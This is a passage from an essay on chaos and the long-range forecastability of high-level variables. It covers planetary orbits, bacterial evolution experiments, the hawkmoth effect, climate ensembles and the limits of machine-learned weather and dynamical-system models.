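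Cecconi and colleagues tested this idea with a simple model in which a chaotic variable slightly disturbs a rotating one. Once the chaotic variable has become unpredictable, it acts like random noise, and its pushes partly cancel out. The error in the rotating variable then grows as $\kappa\sqrt{t}$, where $\kappa$ is the strength of the coupling and $t$ is the number of steps. With $\kappa = 10^{-5}$, this error takes about a million steps to reach 0.01, although errors in the chaotic variable double at every step on average.

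The real planets also disturb one another, and the orbits of the inner ones are chaotic. An error in their positions grows about tenfold every ten million years. In 2009 the astronomers Jacques Laskar and Mickaël Gastineau published 2,501 simulations of the solar system's next five billion years. The only difference between neighbouring runs was 0.38 millimetres in the initial size of Mercury's orbit. At the usual growth rate, that difference reaches the distance from the Earth to the Sun in about 150 million years.

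In about 1% of the runs, Mercury's orbit became so elongated that the planet could collide with Venus or the Sun. In one run the disturbance spread, and Earth risked colliding with another planet after more than three billion years. Whether Mercury survives is a very high-level fact, yet it depends on a difference of less than a millimetre in the starting conditions. The probability that its orbit destabilises, however, depends on large-scale physics. When Laskar and Gastineau left out general relativity, the orbit became unstable in more than half of the runs.

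### Replaying history

Astronomers can simulate the planets' future thousands of times because planets obey known equations. The palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould could only imagine replaying the tape of life to see whether it would turn out the same way. In 1988 the biologist Richard Lenski began an experiment that comes close to doing this. He started twelve populations of the bacterium *E. coli* from almost identical ancestors and gave them all the same small amount of glucose. Every day since then, researchers have moved 1% of each population to a fresh flask, where it grows back through six or seven generations. They also regularly freeze samples, which they can revive later.

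All twelve populations changed in many of the same ways. After 20,000 generations in the flasks, they grew on average about 70% faster than their ancestor. Their cells became larger, and they lost the ability to feed on the sugar ribose. Lenski and his colleagues later found that a simple curve fitted to the early measurements of fitness predicted the later ones well. Anyone who knew the ancestor and the food could therefore have used this pattern to forecast a new population's fitness without knowing which mutations it would acquire.

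The populations did differ in their use of citrate. The flasks had always contained it, but *E. coli* normally can't feed on it when oxygen is present. After about 31,500 generations, one population began to feed on citrate and grew much denser. The other eleven still hadn't done so after more than 60,000 generations.

Zachary Blount, Christina Borland and Lenski used the frozen samples to find out whether this was a single rare mutation or whether something earlier had made it more likely. In 2008 they reported three sets of replays started from different points in the population's history, including the original ancestor. Citrate use evolved in four of 72 replays in the first set, five of 340 in the second and eight of 2,800 in the third. All 17 successes came from cells of generation 20,000 or later. Long before any visible change, one or more mutations had apparently made citrate use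 more likely to evolve.

Later work by another group suggests that this rarity was partly due to the conditions. In 2016 Dustin Van Hofwegen, Carolyn Hovde and Scott Minnich reported that *E. coli* evolved the use of citrate many times, often within 100 generations, when they selected for it directly. The chance of such a change therefore depends heavily on a high-level fact, the environment, even though nobody could have forecast from the ancestor which of Lenski's flasks would change.

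Matthew Salganik, Peter Dodds and Duncan Watts ran a comparable experiment on popular culture, the Music Lab, and published the results in 2006. They let 14,341 visitors to a website listen to 48 songs by unknown bands, rate them and download any they liked. Some visitors saw only the names of the songs and bands. The others belonged to one of eight "worlds" and could also see how often earlier visitors to their own world had downloaded each song. All eight worlds started with no downloads. In a second version, the website also sorted the songs by popularity.

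In every world, the download counts made popular songs more popular and unpopular songs less popular, and this effect was stronger when the website sorted the songs. But different songs won in different worlds. "Lockdown" by the band 52metro came first in one world and 40th in another, and it ranked 26th among visitors who couldn't see the counts. Quality, measured by how songs ranked among those visitors, still mattered, since the best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well.

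Pólya's urn shows how copying can produce this pattern. The urn starts with one red ball and one blue ball. Someone repeatedly draws a ball at random and puts it back with another of the same colour. The share of red balls eventually settles, but every final share from 0 to 100% is equally likely. At the start, the best forecast is 50%, give or take 29 percentage points. If the share is about 70% after 100 draws, the final share will be about 70%, give or take 4.5 points. The early draws largely decide the outcome, and after them a simple summary, the current share of red balls, is enough to predict it.

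The urn explains how a market could be unpredictable at first and stable later, though it is too simple to describe the Music Lab fully because its balls, unlike songs, don't differ in quality. It also shows why adding participants might not make the outcome more predictable. A million later draws can't average out the effect of the first ten if each draw tends to repeat earlier results.

### What an after-the-fact category is

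Suppose that a national lottery uses the decay of a radioactive atom to choose between red and blue, with equal chances. The next morning, a hundred newspapers report the result. Let $R$ be the colour and $X_i$ the report in the $i$th newspaper. If the reports contain no mistakes, anyone can learn the colour from a single newspaper, so

$$H(R \mid X_i) = 0$$

for every newspaper. If the journalists also write independently, then once we know the colour, one report doesn't help us guess anything else about another:

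$$I(X_i; X_j \mid R) = 0$$

The same holds for larger groups of newspapers. The colour therefore satisfies both redundancy and mediation, and is an exact natural latent. But if $M_0$ is any summary of the world from before the draw, then

$$I(R; M_0) = 0$$

No earlier measurement could have improved on an even guess.

Small errors make little difference. If each newspaper independently misprints the colour one time in a thousand, a reader of one report has about 0.011 bits of uncertainty left about the colour. By Wentworth and Lorell's theorem, any other latent that fully explains how two reports are related must determine the colour to within about 0.023 bits. Two readers with very different ways of thinking could therefore both recover the result, though neither could have forecast it.

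An after-the-fact category is a high-level variable of this kind, which fits the world well once the event has happened but shares almost no information with earlier summaries. For a variable $C$ with some uncertainty to begin with, a simple measure of how forecastable it was is

$$F = \frac{I(C; M_0)}{H(C)}$$

which is the fraction of its uncertainty that the earlier summary removes. It is 0 for the lottery. If we measure the temperature of gas in a sealed, insulated box today, $F$ for its temperature next month is close to 1. For the ten coins that all copy the leftmost one, the initial count of heads gives an $F$ of about 0.08.

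A forecaster can usually be right even when $F$ is low. If Mercury has a 1% chance of losing its stable orbit, the outcome has only about 0.08 bits of entropy before any further measurements. Those measurements might remove almost none of it, and a forecast that Mercury will stay in its orbit would still have a 99% chance of being right. The lottery is harder to forecast because its outcomes are equally likely.

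Landry's objection is right about cases like the lottery. Many different minds can converge on a natural abstraction that nobody could have forecast. This is consistent with Wentworth and Lorell's theorems, which don't require a natural latent to be forecastable. An argument that relies on natural abstractions for long-range forecasts therefore needs evidence that those particular abstractions were forecastable.

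Such categories can still be useful for prediction, and the objection goes too far if it implies otherwise. On the day after the draw, we can use the lottery result to predict what the weekly magazines will print and which tickets people will throw away, because people have copied the result and acted on it. We can't use the colour on the stadium's screens in this way, since an official picks it afresh each day. Similarly, once a population of bacteria can use citrate, we can predict that it will grow denser in the same medium.

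Some after-the-fact categories are harder to forecast because nobody has thought of them beforehand. The lottery's organisers know that the result will be red or blue, so they can state the odds. In the earlier example of self-revising factories, nobody could have listed in advance all the copying errors that might spread. A forecaster might still estimate how often new variants will appear, as biologists do for mutations, but couldn't assign a probability to each one. Landry's argument is stronger for the factories than for the lottery, because the forecaster doesn't know all the possible outcomes, let alone which one will occur.

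### Frozen accidents

The physicist Murray Gell-Mann used the term "frozen accidents" for chance events with lasting and widespread consequences. His example was Henry VIII, who became king of England because his older brother Arthur died young. As a result, countless coins and documents bear Henry's name, and a historian can infer from any one of them who was king. Someone studying England before Arthur's death could have estimated each heir's chances of becoming king, but couldn't have known whose name would appear on the coins.

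Gell-Mann thought that most accidents have little lasting effect, which seems right, since almost no molecular collision affects the pressure of a gas. But many important facts are still accidents. Languages, borders and the names of towns all depend a good deal on chance events whose effects lasted. How common after-the-fact categories are therefore depends on whether we count events or the high-level facts that people care about.

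In these experiments, general patterns tended to repeat more often than particular details. All twelve bacterial populations became fitter, but only one evolved the ability to use citrate early on. All eight worlds in the Music Lab developed hits, but the songs that became hits differed between worlds. If this holds more widely, it should be easier to forecast that a country will have a capital than which town it will be. Citrate use doesn't fit the pattern neatly, though, because it is a general ability, and the bacteria that had it changed the environment for everything else in the flask.

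Frozen accidents should be most common where one process amplifies a small difference and another preserves it. Turbulent flows amplify small differences, but few of their eddies leave a lasting record. Living things and societies both amplify and preserve differences, because they copy genes, habits and documents. Accidents should matter less where a system's parts act almost independently, or where selection keeps pushing them towards the same result.

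Nobody has measured $F$ across a broad range of high-level quantities. Researchers could begin by running experiments like Lenski's with many more replicates, all started from the same conditions, and recording which quantities later agree across replicates. If they listed the quantities to count in advance, they would miss developments that nobody had imagined. Waiting until afterwards to make the list would probably lead them to include too many of the surprising ones.

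## Forecasting the distribution of outcomes

When a small accident decides an outcome, a forecaster can still try to state the odds. For some simple chaotic systems, we can calculate those odds exactly. The best-known example is the logistic map, which biologists have used as a rough model of how an animal population changes from one generation to the next:

$$x_{t+1} = 4x_t(1-x_t)$$

Here $x$ is the population as a share of the largest the habitat could hold, so it lies between 0 and 1. Errors double at each step on average, so an error of $10^{-15}$, close to the rounding error of an ordinary computer, grows to the size of the whole range in about 50 steps. By then a forecast of the path is useless, but we can still predict that $x$ will spend about 20.5% of its time below 0.1.

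### Odds that outlast the path

We can derive that figure by replacing $x$ with a variable $u$ between 0 and 1, where $x = \sin^2(\pi u/2)$. The map then becomes a simpler rule that doubles $u$ if it is below 1/2 and otherwise replaces it with $2-2u$. If a million populations have values of $u$ spread evenly from 0 to 1, one step stretches the lower half over the whole range and the upper half over the same range in reverse. The stretching halves the density of each group, so the two together are again spread evenly.

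An even spread of $u$ is therefore an invariant distribution, meaning one that the dynamics leave unchanged. In terms of $x$, it gives

$$P(x < a) = \frac{2}{\pi}\arcsin\sqrt{a}$$

which is 20.5% for $a = 0.1$. The middle tenth of the range, from 0.45 to 0.55, gets only 6.4%.

Almost every starting value leads to a path with these long-run shares. There are exceptions, such as a population that starts at exactly 0.75 and stays there, but the probability of picking one at random is zero. Werndl (2009), in *What Are the New Implications of Chaos for Unpredictability?*, calls a distribution with this property a physical measure. Mathematicians have proved that the equations in Lorenz's 1963 paper also have a physical measure.

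In the short run, a forecaster can do better than these shares. Suppose we know only that the population is below 0.1 now. The chance that it will be below 0.1 is 50% at the next step, then 25%, 12.5%, 19% and 22% over the four steps after that. From the sixth step on, the chance stays within one percentage point of the long-run share of 20.5%, so what we knew at the start has almost no effect on the odds.

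Werndl argues that this fading, which follows from mixing, is the kind of unpredictability that distinguishes chaotic systems from other deterministic systems. She rejects the more familiar view that rapid error growth distinguishes them, because errors also grow quickly in some non-chaotic systems.

She also rejects the philosopher Peter Smith's suggestion that chaos combines large-scale predictability with small-scale unpredictability. Smith had in mind systems like Lorenz's, whose paths all approach a small region of the possible states, called an attractor, and then move unpredictably within it. But billiard balls that never lose energy are chaotic and have no attractor. A system can also approach an attractor without being chaotic, so the combination is neither universal among chaotic systems nor unique to them.

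If Werndl is right, a defender of natural abstractions can't infer from a system's chaos that its large-scale quantities must be predictable. Chaos makes old measurements useless for prediction, but the distribution of outcomes may be narrow, as it is for gas pressure, or broad, as it is for the logistic map.

### A small change in the law

The number 4 in the logistic map is one setting of a parameter $r$, which measures how fast the population grows when it is small:

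$$x_{t+1} = r\,x_t(1-x_t)$$

At $r = 3.82$, the population wanders irregularly between about 0.16 and 0.96. At $r = 3.83$, less than 0.3% higher, almost every path settles into a cycle of three values, roughly 0.156, 0.505 and 0.957. A forecaster who thought $r$ was 3.82 when it was really 3.83 would expect the population to spend part of its time between 0.2 and 0.5, but it would eventually spend none there.

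An equally small error in the starting population would not have changed the long-run shares under either law. So a forecaster who predicts only odds, rather than the path, no longer needs a precise starting state but still needs to know the law.

### One climate run thirty times

Climate scientists can test how much a tiny difference in the starting state matters when the law is the same. In 2015 Jennifer Kay and colleagues described the Community Earth System Model (CESM) Large Ensemble, which simulated the climate from 1920 to 2100 thirty times with one model. Every run used the same history of greenhouse gases and other influences, followed by the same very-high-emissions scenario. The runs differed only in their starting air temperatures, by about a hundred-trillionth of a degree.

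Within weeks, the runs had entirely different weather, and their regional climates differed for decades. Between 1963 and 2012, winters in parts of North America became colder in some runs and several degrees warmer in others. Clara Deser and colleagues later estimated that chance changes in atmospheric circulation caused about a third of the continent's observed winter warming over those 50 years.

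The runs differed much less in global temperature. Every run warmed by more than four degrees by 2100, and in any given year the runs were within a few tenths of a degree of each other. Some had decades with little or no global warming, but these came at different times in different runs.

Averaging the runs shows what they have in common, which climate scientists call the forced response. If chance alone makes a region's trend vary by about one degree from run to run, the average of thirty runs is uncertain by only about 0.18 degrees. The real Earth is like a single run, so its trend would still typically differ from the forced response by about one degree. In this model, long-term global warming is therefore forecastable for a given path of emissions, but for the 50-year winter trend in a particular region, the runs give only a range and some odds within it.

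The ensemble probably understates the range. All the runs began with the same ocean state, whose effects can persist in slow currents for decades. A later ensemble of 100 runs, with a newer version of the model, included several different ocean states. Both ensembles also leave out a larger source of uncertainty, errors in the model itself, which repeated runs do not reveal. Among climate models of that generation, estimates of the eventual warming from doubled carbon dioxide ranged from about 2.1 to 4.7 degrees.

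### When the model is slightly wrong

Landry's claims about chaos do not apply to probabilities, so he needs a further argument to extend his objection to probability forecasts. Frigg, Bradley and colleagues (2014) may provide one in *Laplace's Demon and the Adventures of His Apprentices*. They argue that if a nonlinear model's equations are even slightly wrong, its probability forecasts can be seriously misleading. They call this the hawkmoth effect, by analogy with the butterfly effect.

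Their example is a pond of fast-breeding fish. The forecaster uses the logistic map with $r = 4$, and each step is a week. The true law is

$$x_{t+1} = 0.9\,\big[4x_t(1-x_t)\big] + 0.1\,\big[\tfrac{16}{5}\,x_t(1-2x_t^2+x_t^3)\big]$$

The two laws' predictions for the following week never differ by more than 0.005. Frigg and colleagues took 1,024 starting values consistent with one measurement of the pond, ran them under both laws, and counted how many fell into each of 32 equal intervals. The two distributions overlapped fairly well after four weeks but hardly at all after eight. When they repeated the test from 2,048 different starting points, the eight-week forecast was close to the truth only about a quarter of the time. In almost half the cases, the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the distributions was at least 10 bits, out of a possible maximum of 15.

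Frigg and colleagues then imagined a casino that takes bets on the fish population four weeks ahead and uses the slightly wrong model to set its odds. The gamblers know nothing that the casino doesn't. Each bets a tenth of their money on every outcome whose stated probability falls in a certain band. After 2,500 rounds, seven of the nine gamblers had at least ten times the money they started with. In a further test, casinos that each had a million pounds played from the 2,048 starting points, and all of them went bankrupt within 40 rounds.

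The forecast was too confident because the forecaster allowed for errors in measuring the fish but not for errors in the law. An error of 0.005 that doubles every week fills the whole range in about eight weeks, whether it comes from the measurement or the law. One remedy is to add a small random error to each copy at every step. Weather forecasters have done something similar since the 1990s. With enough added error, the pond forecast would be vaguer, but it would no longer rule out what actually happens.

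The remedy requires some idea of how wrong the law is. Frigg and colleagues consider a related proposal, averaging the forecasts of many models. They object that nobody can list all the possible models and that there is no obvious way to weight them. This objection is strong when a forecaster has no record of past errors to learn from, but a weather service can measure its errors every day.

They suggest instead that the casino should never treat any outcome as less than 20% likely, whatever the model implies. This kept the casino in business in their simulation, but mainly by making its odds very poor for customers. With 32 intervals, a customer who wanted to cover every outcome would have to stake at least £6.40 for each pound paid out.

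At 16 and 32 weeks, the two laws' distributions again look similar to each other, and to the logistic map's invariant distribution. This is possible because, unlike the logistic map at $r = 3.83$, neither law has a stable cycle. Frigg and colleagues warn against expecting the same of other systems, and add that the climate has no invariant distribution while outside influences keep changing it.

### How common the problem is

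Frigg and colleagues use structural stability to argue that the pond is not a special case. A system is structurally stable if any small enough change to its law only slightly distorts its pattern of paths. Mathematicians have shown that many systems lack this property, and nobody has shown that complicated models of the real world have it. Frigg and colleagues conclude that anyone who forecasts with a nonlinear model should first show that the model is structurally stable.

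Nabergall, Navas and Winsberg (2017), in *An Antidote for Hawkmoths*, accept that an error in a model sometimes ruins forecasts faster than ordinary chaos does, but they ask how common this is. Structural stability is a poor guide to how common it is, because a system can lack it even if almost all the laws close to its own behave in the same way. The logistic map at $r = 4$ is an example. Some values of $r$ arbitrarily close to 4 produce a stable cycle, but the share of values that do shrinks as $r$ approaches 4.

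Structural stability wouldn't have prevented the pond forecast from failing either. With structural stability, the paths of the two pond laws match one to one after a slight relabelling of the states. But the relabelling also shifts the starting point a little, and chaos amplifies the shift. So a forecast can fail at eight weeks even though the overall pattern of paths is right.

Mayo-Wilson (2015), in *Structural Chaos*, defines the hawkmoth effect precisely without relying on structural stability. A set of models is structurally chaotic at a law if, for any starting state and any region of possible states, at every late enough time some model in the set that is as close to the law as we like puts the system in that region. Mayo-Wilson proves that, under mild conditions, this holds whenever the law is chaotic and the set includes every model that the available data can't distinguish from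 the law.

The theorem applies to individual paths, so it is less alarming for forecasters than it sounds. It requires the set of models to include laws that jump at isolated points. Changing the law at a single point on a path can then send that path somewhere new. For the logistic map, almost no other path reaches that point, so the long-run distribution stays the same. Mayo-Wilson acknowledges that his definition doesn't use probability, and he connects the result to the problem of induction, since many different laws always fit the same past.

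Goodwin and Winsberg (2016), in *Missing the Forest for the Fish*, read the case against climate models as an argument by analogy with the pond, and argue that the analogy is limited. One difference is that the casino took bets on which narrow interval the population would be in during a particular week, whereas many climate projections concern averages over decades.

Other projections are much closer to the casino's bets. In 2009 the British government published UKCP09, a set of projections that gave probabilities for things like the temperature of the hottest day in central London in 2080. Frigg and colleagues single it out as an example of the forecasts that the hawkmoth effect could make unreliable. They also say that their argument casts no doubt on human-caused climate change, for which there is evidence from basic physics and observation.

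Frigg and Smith (2022), in *An ineffective antidote for hawkmoths*, maintain that errors in a structurally unstable model limit its probability forecasts in principle, and that the criticisms by Winsberg and his co-authors fail. Lam (2021), in *Climate modelling and structural stability*, remarks that people sometimes use the name "hawkmoth effect" a bit loosely, which may explain part of the disagreement. The pond example shows that a small error in the law can ruin a probability forecast. It doesn't show that this usually happens, and the critics are right to want evidence for each kind of model and each kind of question. But there is rarely any record to supply that evidence for detailed forecasts many decades ahead, so the warning applies most strongly to them.

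### Slow changes in world politics

Political forecasters have no agreed equations and can't run history thirty times. The psychologist Philip Tetlock found in earlier work that the accuracy of expert predictions on many political questions fell towards chance about five years ahead. In a 2023 study, he and his colleagues gave forecasters an easier task by choosing things that change slowly and rarely. The questions were which countries would acquire nuclear weapons and which countries' borders would change. Specialists and generalists had given probabilities in 1988 and 1997, for periods of 5, 10 and 25 years.

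Accuracy on rare events is easy to overrate. The Brier score, a common measure of accuracy, is the average squared gap between the stated probability and the result, where the result is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. If an event happens in 5% of cases, someone who says 5% every time scores 0.0475 without knowing anything about the individual cases. Comparing specialists with generalists on the same questions is therefore more informative than either group's score alone.

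The specialists beat the generalists on nuclear weapons but not on borders, where accuracy also fell faster over longer forecasts. One possible reason is that a weapons programme takes years and needs reactors or enrichment plants, which specialists can track, while borders can stay fixed for decades and then change all at once. A forecast made in 1988 from how rarely European borders had moved in the preceding decades would have been badly wrong within five years, because the Soviet Union, Yugoslavia and Czechoslovakia broke up. These breakups had causes in common, so they provide far fewer separate tests than the number of new states suggests.

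Tetlock and his colleagues then asked how the scores would have changed if history had gone differently. The specialists' advantage would have been larger if Iran had acquired a nuclear weapon before 2022, and would have disappeared if there had been a nuclear war. The study is good evidence that some political risks can be partly forecast over long periods, but it can't establish how reliable such forecasts are in general, because a single event could have erased the specialists' advantage.

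### When a forecaster can trust the odds

Long-run odds taken from a record are reliable only if the law that produced the record still holds. A weather service can check this directly. If it gives a 20% chance of rain on 1,000 days, and the days are roughly independent, it should rain on about 200 of them, give or take 13. A persistent mismatch would mean that either the model is faulty or the climate is changing. Nobody can make the same check on 25-year forecasts within a working lifetime.

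The conditions that drive the system also have to stay within the range that the record covers. In the 800,000 years before industrialisation, the concentration of carbon dioxide in the air never rose much above 300 parts per million. It is now about 430, and in the scenario used for the CESM runs it passes 900 by 2100. No record of past weather can supply the odds for such a climate, so forecasters have to rely on physics that they can test separately. That physics is very reliable for how carbon dioxide absorbs heat but much less reliable for how clouds will respond, which is one reason forecasters are more certain that the climate will warm than they are of exactly how much.

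The hardest case is a system in which one of the possible outcomes changes the law itself, as a nuclear war would, or a new variant in the self-revising factories. The original odds then hold only until such an event occurs. Suppose the chance of one is $q$ in each year, and an outcome has probability $p$ over $T$ years if none occurs. If we know nothing about what would happen afterwards, the outcome's overall probability $P$ can be anywhere in the range

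$$(1-q)^T p \;\le\; P \;\le\; (1-q)^T p + 1 - (1-q)^T$$

With $p$ at 20% and $q$ at 1%, the range after 25 years is about 16% to 38%. If $p$ is also 20% over a century, the range is 7% to 71%, too wide to guide most decisions. A forecaster can narrow it only by showing that law-changing events are rarer than 1% a year, or by working out what would follow them.

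## Trained networks as forecasters of chaotic systems

Unlike the fish-pond forecaster, who started with a slightly wrong equation, a trained network has to learn one from a record of past behaviour. Weather is a good test of such learning because it is chaotic, its record is long, and forecasters can score rival forecasting systems on the same days.

### Weather out to fifteen days

Most learned weather models train on ERA5, a reconstruction of the world's weather over recent decades. The network takes the temperature, wind, pressure and humidity at each point of a grid and learns to output their values some hours later. To forecast further ahead, it uses its own output as the next input.

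The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) began issuing AIFS ENS, a learned ensemble of 51 forecasts, alongside its physics-based ensemble on 1 July 2025. A second version followed in May 2026. ECMWF's *2025 forecast evaluation met with positive feedback* puts the errors of its learned forecasts 5 to 15% below those of the physics-based model for most variables, out to 15 days. For rain, this gives up to one extra day of warning. The learned forecasts also predict tropical cyclone tracks better but tend to underestimate the storms' intensity.

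Forecasters usually score an ensemble by the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS). If $X$ and $X'$ are independent draws from the forecast distribution and $y$ is what actually happened,

$$\text{CRPS} = E|X-y| - \tfrac{1}{2}E|X-X'|$$

and lower scores are better. Suppose tomorrow's temperature will be either 10 or 14 degrees, with equal chances. Someone who gives even odds on the two scores 1 whichever happens, while someone who simply says 12 degrees scores 2.

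*Efficient probabilistic weather forecasting at quarter-degree resolution with two-sided transport attention* (2026) presents a learned ensemble that beat ECMWF's physics-based one on this score for all 600 combinations of 20 quantities and 30 lead times. For daily rainfall, its advantage shrank from 21% at one day to 3% at 15 days. A smaller system, *Sonny-ENS* (2026), beat the physics-based ensemble on 96% of the 570 combinations tested for 2022.

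These scores slightly overstate the learned systems' skill, because the forecasts start from ERA5, which isn't available in time for a real forecast. When *Sonny-ENS* started from the analysis available to forecasters on the day, its score was 9 to 14% worse after one day but less than 1.5% worse after day 10, when the details of the starting state matter much less. The general pattern also has exceptions. For wind speed, *AI and physics-based weather forecasting* (2026) found ECMWF's uncorrected learned ensemble considerably worse than the physics-based one at every lead time, although statistical correction removed most of the difference.

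The learned systems seem to forecast better within the usual two-week limit without extending it much. *Stochastically Perturbed Weights* (2026) makes ensembles by randomly changing the weights of networks that normally give a single forecast, and compares them with the learned ensemble AIFS ENS. AIFS ENS scored best at every lead time. But by day 15 the scores had fallen towards that of a forecast based only on long-run frequencies, and one of the perturbed networks did slightly worse than that forecast.

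For forecasts beyond two weeks, some researchers no longer train networks to predict detailed weather. In *S2S-JEPA*, Dong and Mengaldo (2026) train a network to predict a compressed description of the future state that leaves out details nobody can forecast at that range. Its skill was comparable to that of ECMWF's physics-based ensemble, and better on several measures in weeks five and six. *Long-Range Distillation* (2025) reaches similar skill by using one learned model to simulate over 10,000 years of climate, then training a second to make long-range forecasts in a single step. Matching the physics-based ensemble is a modest result, because the ensemble has little skill at these ranges, which forecasters call a "predictability desert" (Dong and Mengaldo 2026). But matching it without predicting the details is some evidence that the slow, large-scale quantities contain most of what was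 forecastable.

### What the learned models leave out

In Lorenz's account of turbulence, the prediction horizon is finite because the smallest errors grow fastest. Selz and Craig (2023), in *Can artificial intelligence-based weather prediction models simulate the butterfly effect?*, tested whether Pangu-Weather, a learned model, reproduces this rapid early growth. They ran it from almost identical starting states and found that it did not.

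Their follow-up, *Can AI-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?* (2026), tested six models, including one that combines a network with a conventional fluid solver. The starting states differed by a thousandth of the usual uncertainty. In a physics-based model with a 2.5-kilometre grid, the variance of the winds across runs grew about 100,000-fold in 12 hours, mostly where it was raining. Some of the learned models showed no fast growth. In others the differences grew quickly at first, but as evenly spread numerical noise unrelated to rain. For two models this growth vanished when Selz and Craig ran them on a different type of processor.

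After about two days, differences grew at similar rates in all the models, learned or physics-based, doubling roughly once a day. This helps explain how the learned models can forecast well without reproducing the butterfly effect. Selz and Craig cite an estimate that the fast growth would dominate only if forecasters cut starting errors to about a tenth of their current size. The learned models are therefore a reasonable guide to forecasts from present measurements, but a poor guide to how much forecasts would improve with better measurements.

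*Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade* (Chen, Oskarsson and colleagues, 2026) examined four models built to produce ensembles. In all four, differences between runs spread from smaller scales to larger ones, as they should, but the models struggled to reproduce the fast early growth at small scales. The evidence for this struggle comes mainly from one model, because the other three began with differences already near their maximum at the smallest scale the study followed over time, about 400 kilometres, so there was no early growth to reproduce.

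Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, trace both the missing butterfly effect and the unexpectedly good forecasts to the training data, which leave out small and fast motions. They tested this on a simple model by Lorenz with 8 slow variables and 256 fast ones. They trained one network on only the slow variables, at widely spaced times, and another of the same design on all the variables, at every step of the simulation. The network trained on the full data reproduced something like the butterfly effect, but its forecasts of the slow variables were about seven times worse. In the network trained on less data, errors in the slow variables grew at about an eighth of the true rate.

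A learned law is never exact, and small errors in the fast variables soon spoil predictions of the slow ones. A network that isn't given the fast variables can learn only their average effect, which is a safer basis for a forecast. A perfect simulation from the exact starting state would still have beaten both networks.

Pangu-Weather shows the same trade-off. Its four networks step forward by 24, 6, 3 or 1 hours. Used alone, the 24-hour network gave useful forecasts for 9.3 days and the 1-hour network for 2.0 days, though differences between the 1-hour network's runs grew in a way much closer to that of physics-based models. The 1-hour network also has to take 24 times as many steps, each adding its own error, which confounds the comparison. The Lorenz model allows a better comparison, because networks trained only on the slow variables kept most of their slow error growth even with the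 shortest time step.

The learned system is so much smoother than the real one that it can almost run in reverse. Hassanzadeh and colleagues trained a network on ERA5 to infer earlier weather from later weather, and it was accurate for 6.5 days into the past, compared with 9.1 days into the future. Physical equations with friction can't be run backwards in practice, because tiny errors grow too rapidly.

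These results support Wentworth's view that a forecaster of large-scale quantities can ignore most small-scale detail. They are much weaker evidence that networks learn the right summary from data, because people chose the variables, grid and time step before training.

### Fitting the start to weather that has already happened

Vonich and Hakim (2025), in *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, claim that the atmosphere may be predictable for much longer than two weeks. They ran GraphCast, another learned model, from a past date and compared its forecast with the weather that followed. They then adjusted the starting state slightly to reduce the error, and repeated this process many times.

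Adjustments based on the next 14 days of weather reduced the error at ten days by an average of 86% across 732 starting times in 2020, and by at least 77% in every case. For 61 of these times, the fit was extended to 32 days. Forecasts of the height of the 500-hectopascal pressure surface, a standard measure of large-scale weather, then stayed useful for 27.5 days and detectably better than chance for 33.

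None of these runs is a forecast, because choosing the starting state required knowing the later weather. The baker's transformation shows why such a good fit can have no predictive value. Given any list of ten lefts and rights, even one made by flipping a coin, we can choose the first ten binary digits of a point's starting position so that the point follows the list exactly, but matching the list doesn't help us predict the eleventh step.

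Vonich and Hakim's fit was less trivial than that, since the starting state contained only about 1.6% as many numbers as the weather it had to match. But how long the runs stayed skillful depended on how much later weather they were fitted to. The 32-day fits kept their skill until one day after the fitting period. The 14-day fits lost their advantage near day 30, about 16 days after their fitting period ended, and 16 days is close to the conventional limit. Longer fits also needed finer adjustments. Beyond 14 days, numbers with about seven significant digits gave diminishing returns, so Vonich and Hakim switched to a format with about sixteen, which is more precise than any instrument's measurements of the air.

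They argue that their result still matters because it shows that some starting state leads to the right weather a month later, and perhaps better measurements could find it. This argument holds only if the adjusted state is closer to the real state of the atmosphere, but the adjustments might instead compensate for GraphCast's mistakes. To check, they ran another model, Pangu-Weather, from the adjusted states. Its error at four days fell by 21%, compared with 62% for GraphCast.

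Vonich and Hakim's later paper, *Distinguishing Initial-Condition and Model Error Using Machine-Learning Weather Models* (2026), makes the compensation explanation more likely. For each forecast, they left the starting state unchanged and adjusted about 180,000 numbers that modify the network's weights. This reduced the error over ten days by 76%, while adjusting the starting state reduced it by 79%. So a forecast can be made to fit almost as well without improving the starting state.

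Vonich and Hakim then accepted a change to the starting state only if it also improved Pangu-Weather's forecast. The gain in Pangu-Weather rose from 14% to 21%, and the gain in GraphCast from the new starting state alone fell from 79% to 31%. Some of the correction seems to be real, since it helps both models, but both were trained on ERA5 and could share errors. Vonich and Hakim now say they are less certain that 30-day fits are evidence of a longer limit.

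### Networks trained on many chaotic systems

Weather models learn one system, but other networks train on thousands and then forecast a new one from a short record without further training. Researchers call this zero-shot forecasting. They often measure the length of these forecasts in Lyapunov times, where one Lyapunov time, $1/\lambda$, is the time a small error takes to grow by a factor of $e$. If the starting error is a thousandth of the largest error tolerated, even a network that has learned the law perfectly can forecast for only about seven Lyapunov times.

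In *Panda*, Lai, Bao and Gilpin (2025) trained a network on 20,000 artificial chaotic systems generated with an evolutionary algorithm. They report that it forecasts unfamiliar systems well in the short term and preserves the distribution of their values. It could also forecast systems that vary across space, although it was trained only on systems with a few variables.

In an outside test, *Can Transformers predict system collapse in dynamical systems?* (2026) applied Panda to a model of a food chain. Panda predicted several cycles accurately, but it couldn't reliably reproduce the long-run pattern, and its forecasts could drift towards a fixed point, as if the populations had stopped changing. These are illustrative examples from one system, so they don't show how common the problem is.

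*True Zero-Shot Inference of Dynamical Systems Preserving Long-Term Statistics* (2025) presents DynaMix, a network designed to reproduce the long-run behavior of dynamical systems. The paper compares it with Panda and other pretrained models on 54 systems, using measures such as how much time a path spends in each region. DynaMix could reproduce the long-run shape of chaotic systems that were not in its training data. It also recreated the repeating cycle of a two-variable system, although it had never been trained on one. On ten-step forecasts, it did about as well as the best of the other models, which were trained specifically for short forecasts.

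Panda and DynaMix show that one network can learn many different laws from short records. They are less informative about natural abstractions, because their test systems already consist of a few well-chosen variables, which leaves little to summarise.

### Accurate steps and wrong statistics

A network can predict each step almost perfectly and still get the long run wrong. Suppose a network has learned the logistic map $4x(1-x)$ exactly, except that it rounds every answer to three decimal places. Its error at each step is at most 0.0005. But it can produce only 1,001 different values, so every path must begin to repeat within about a thousand steps. The network will also usually give two populations that are close together the same next value, so they stay together forever, whereas under the true law they would separate.

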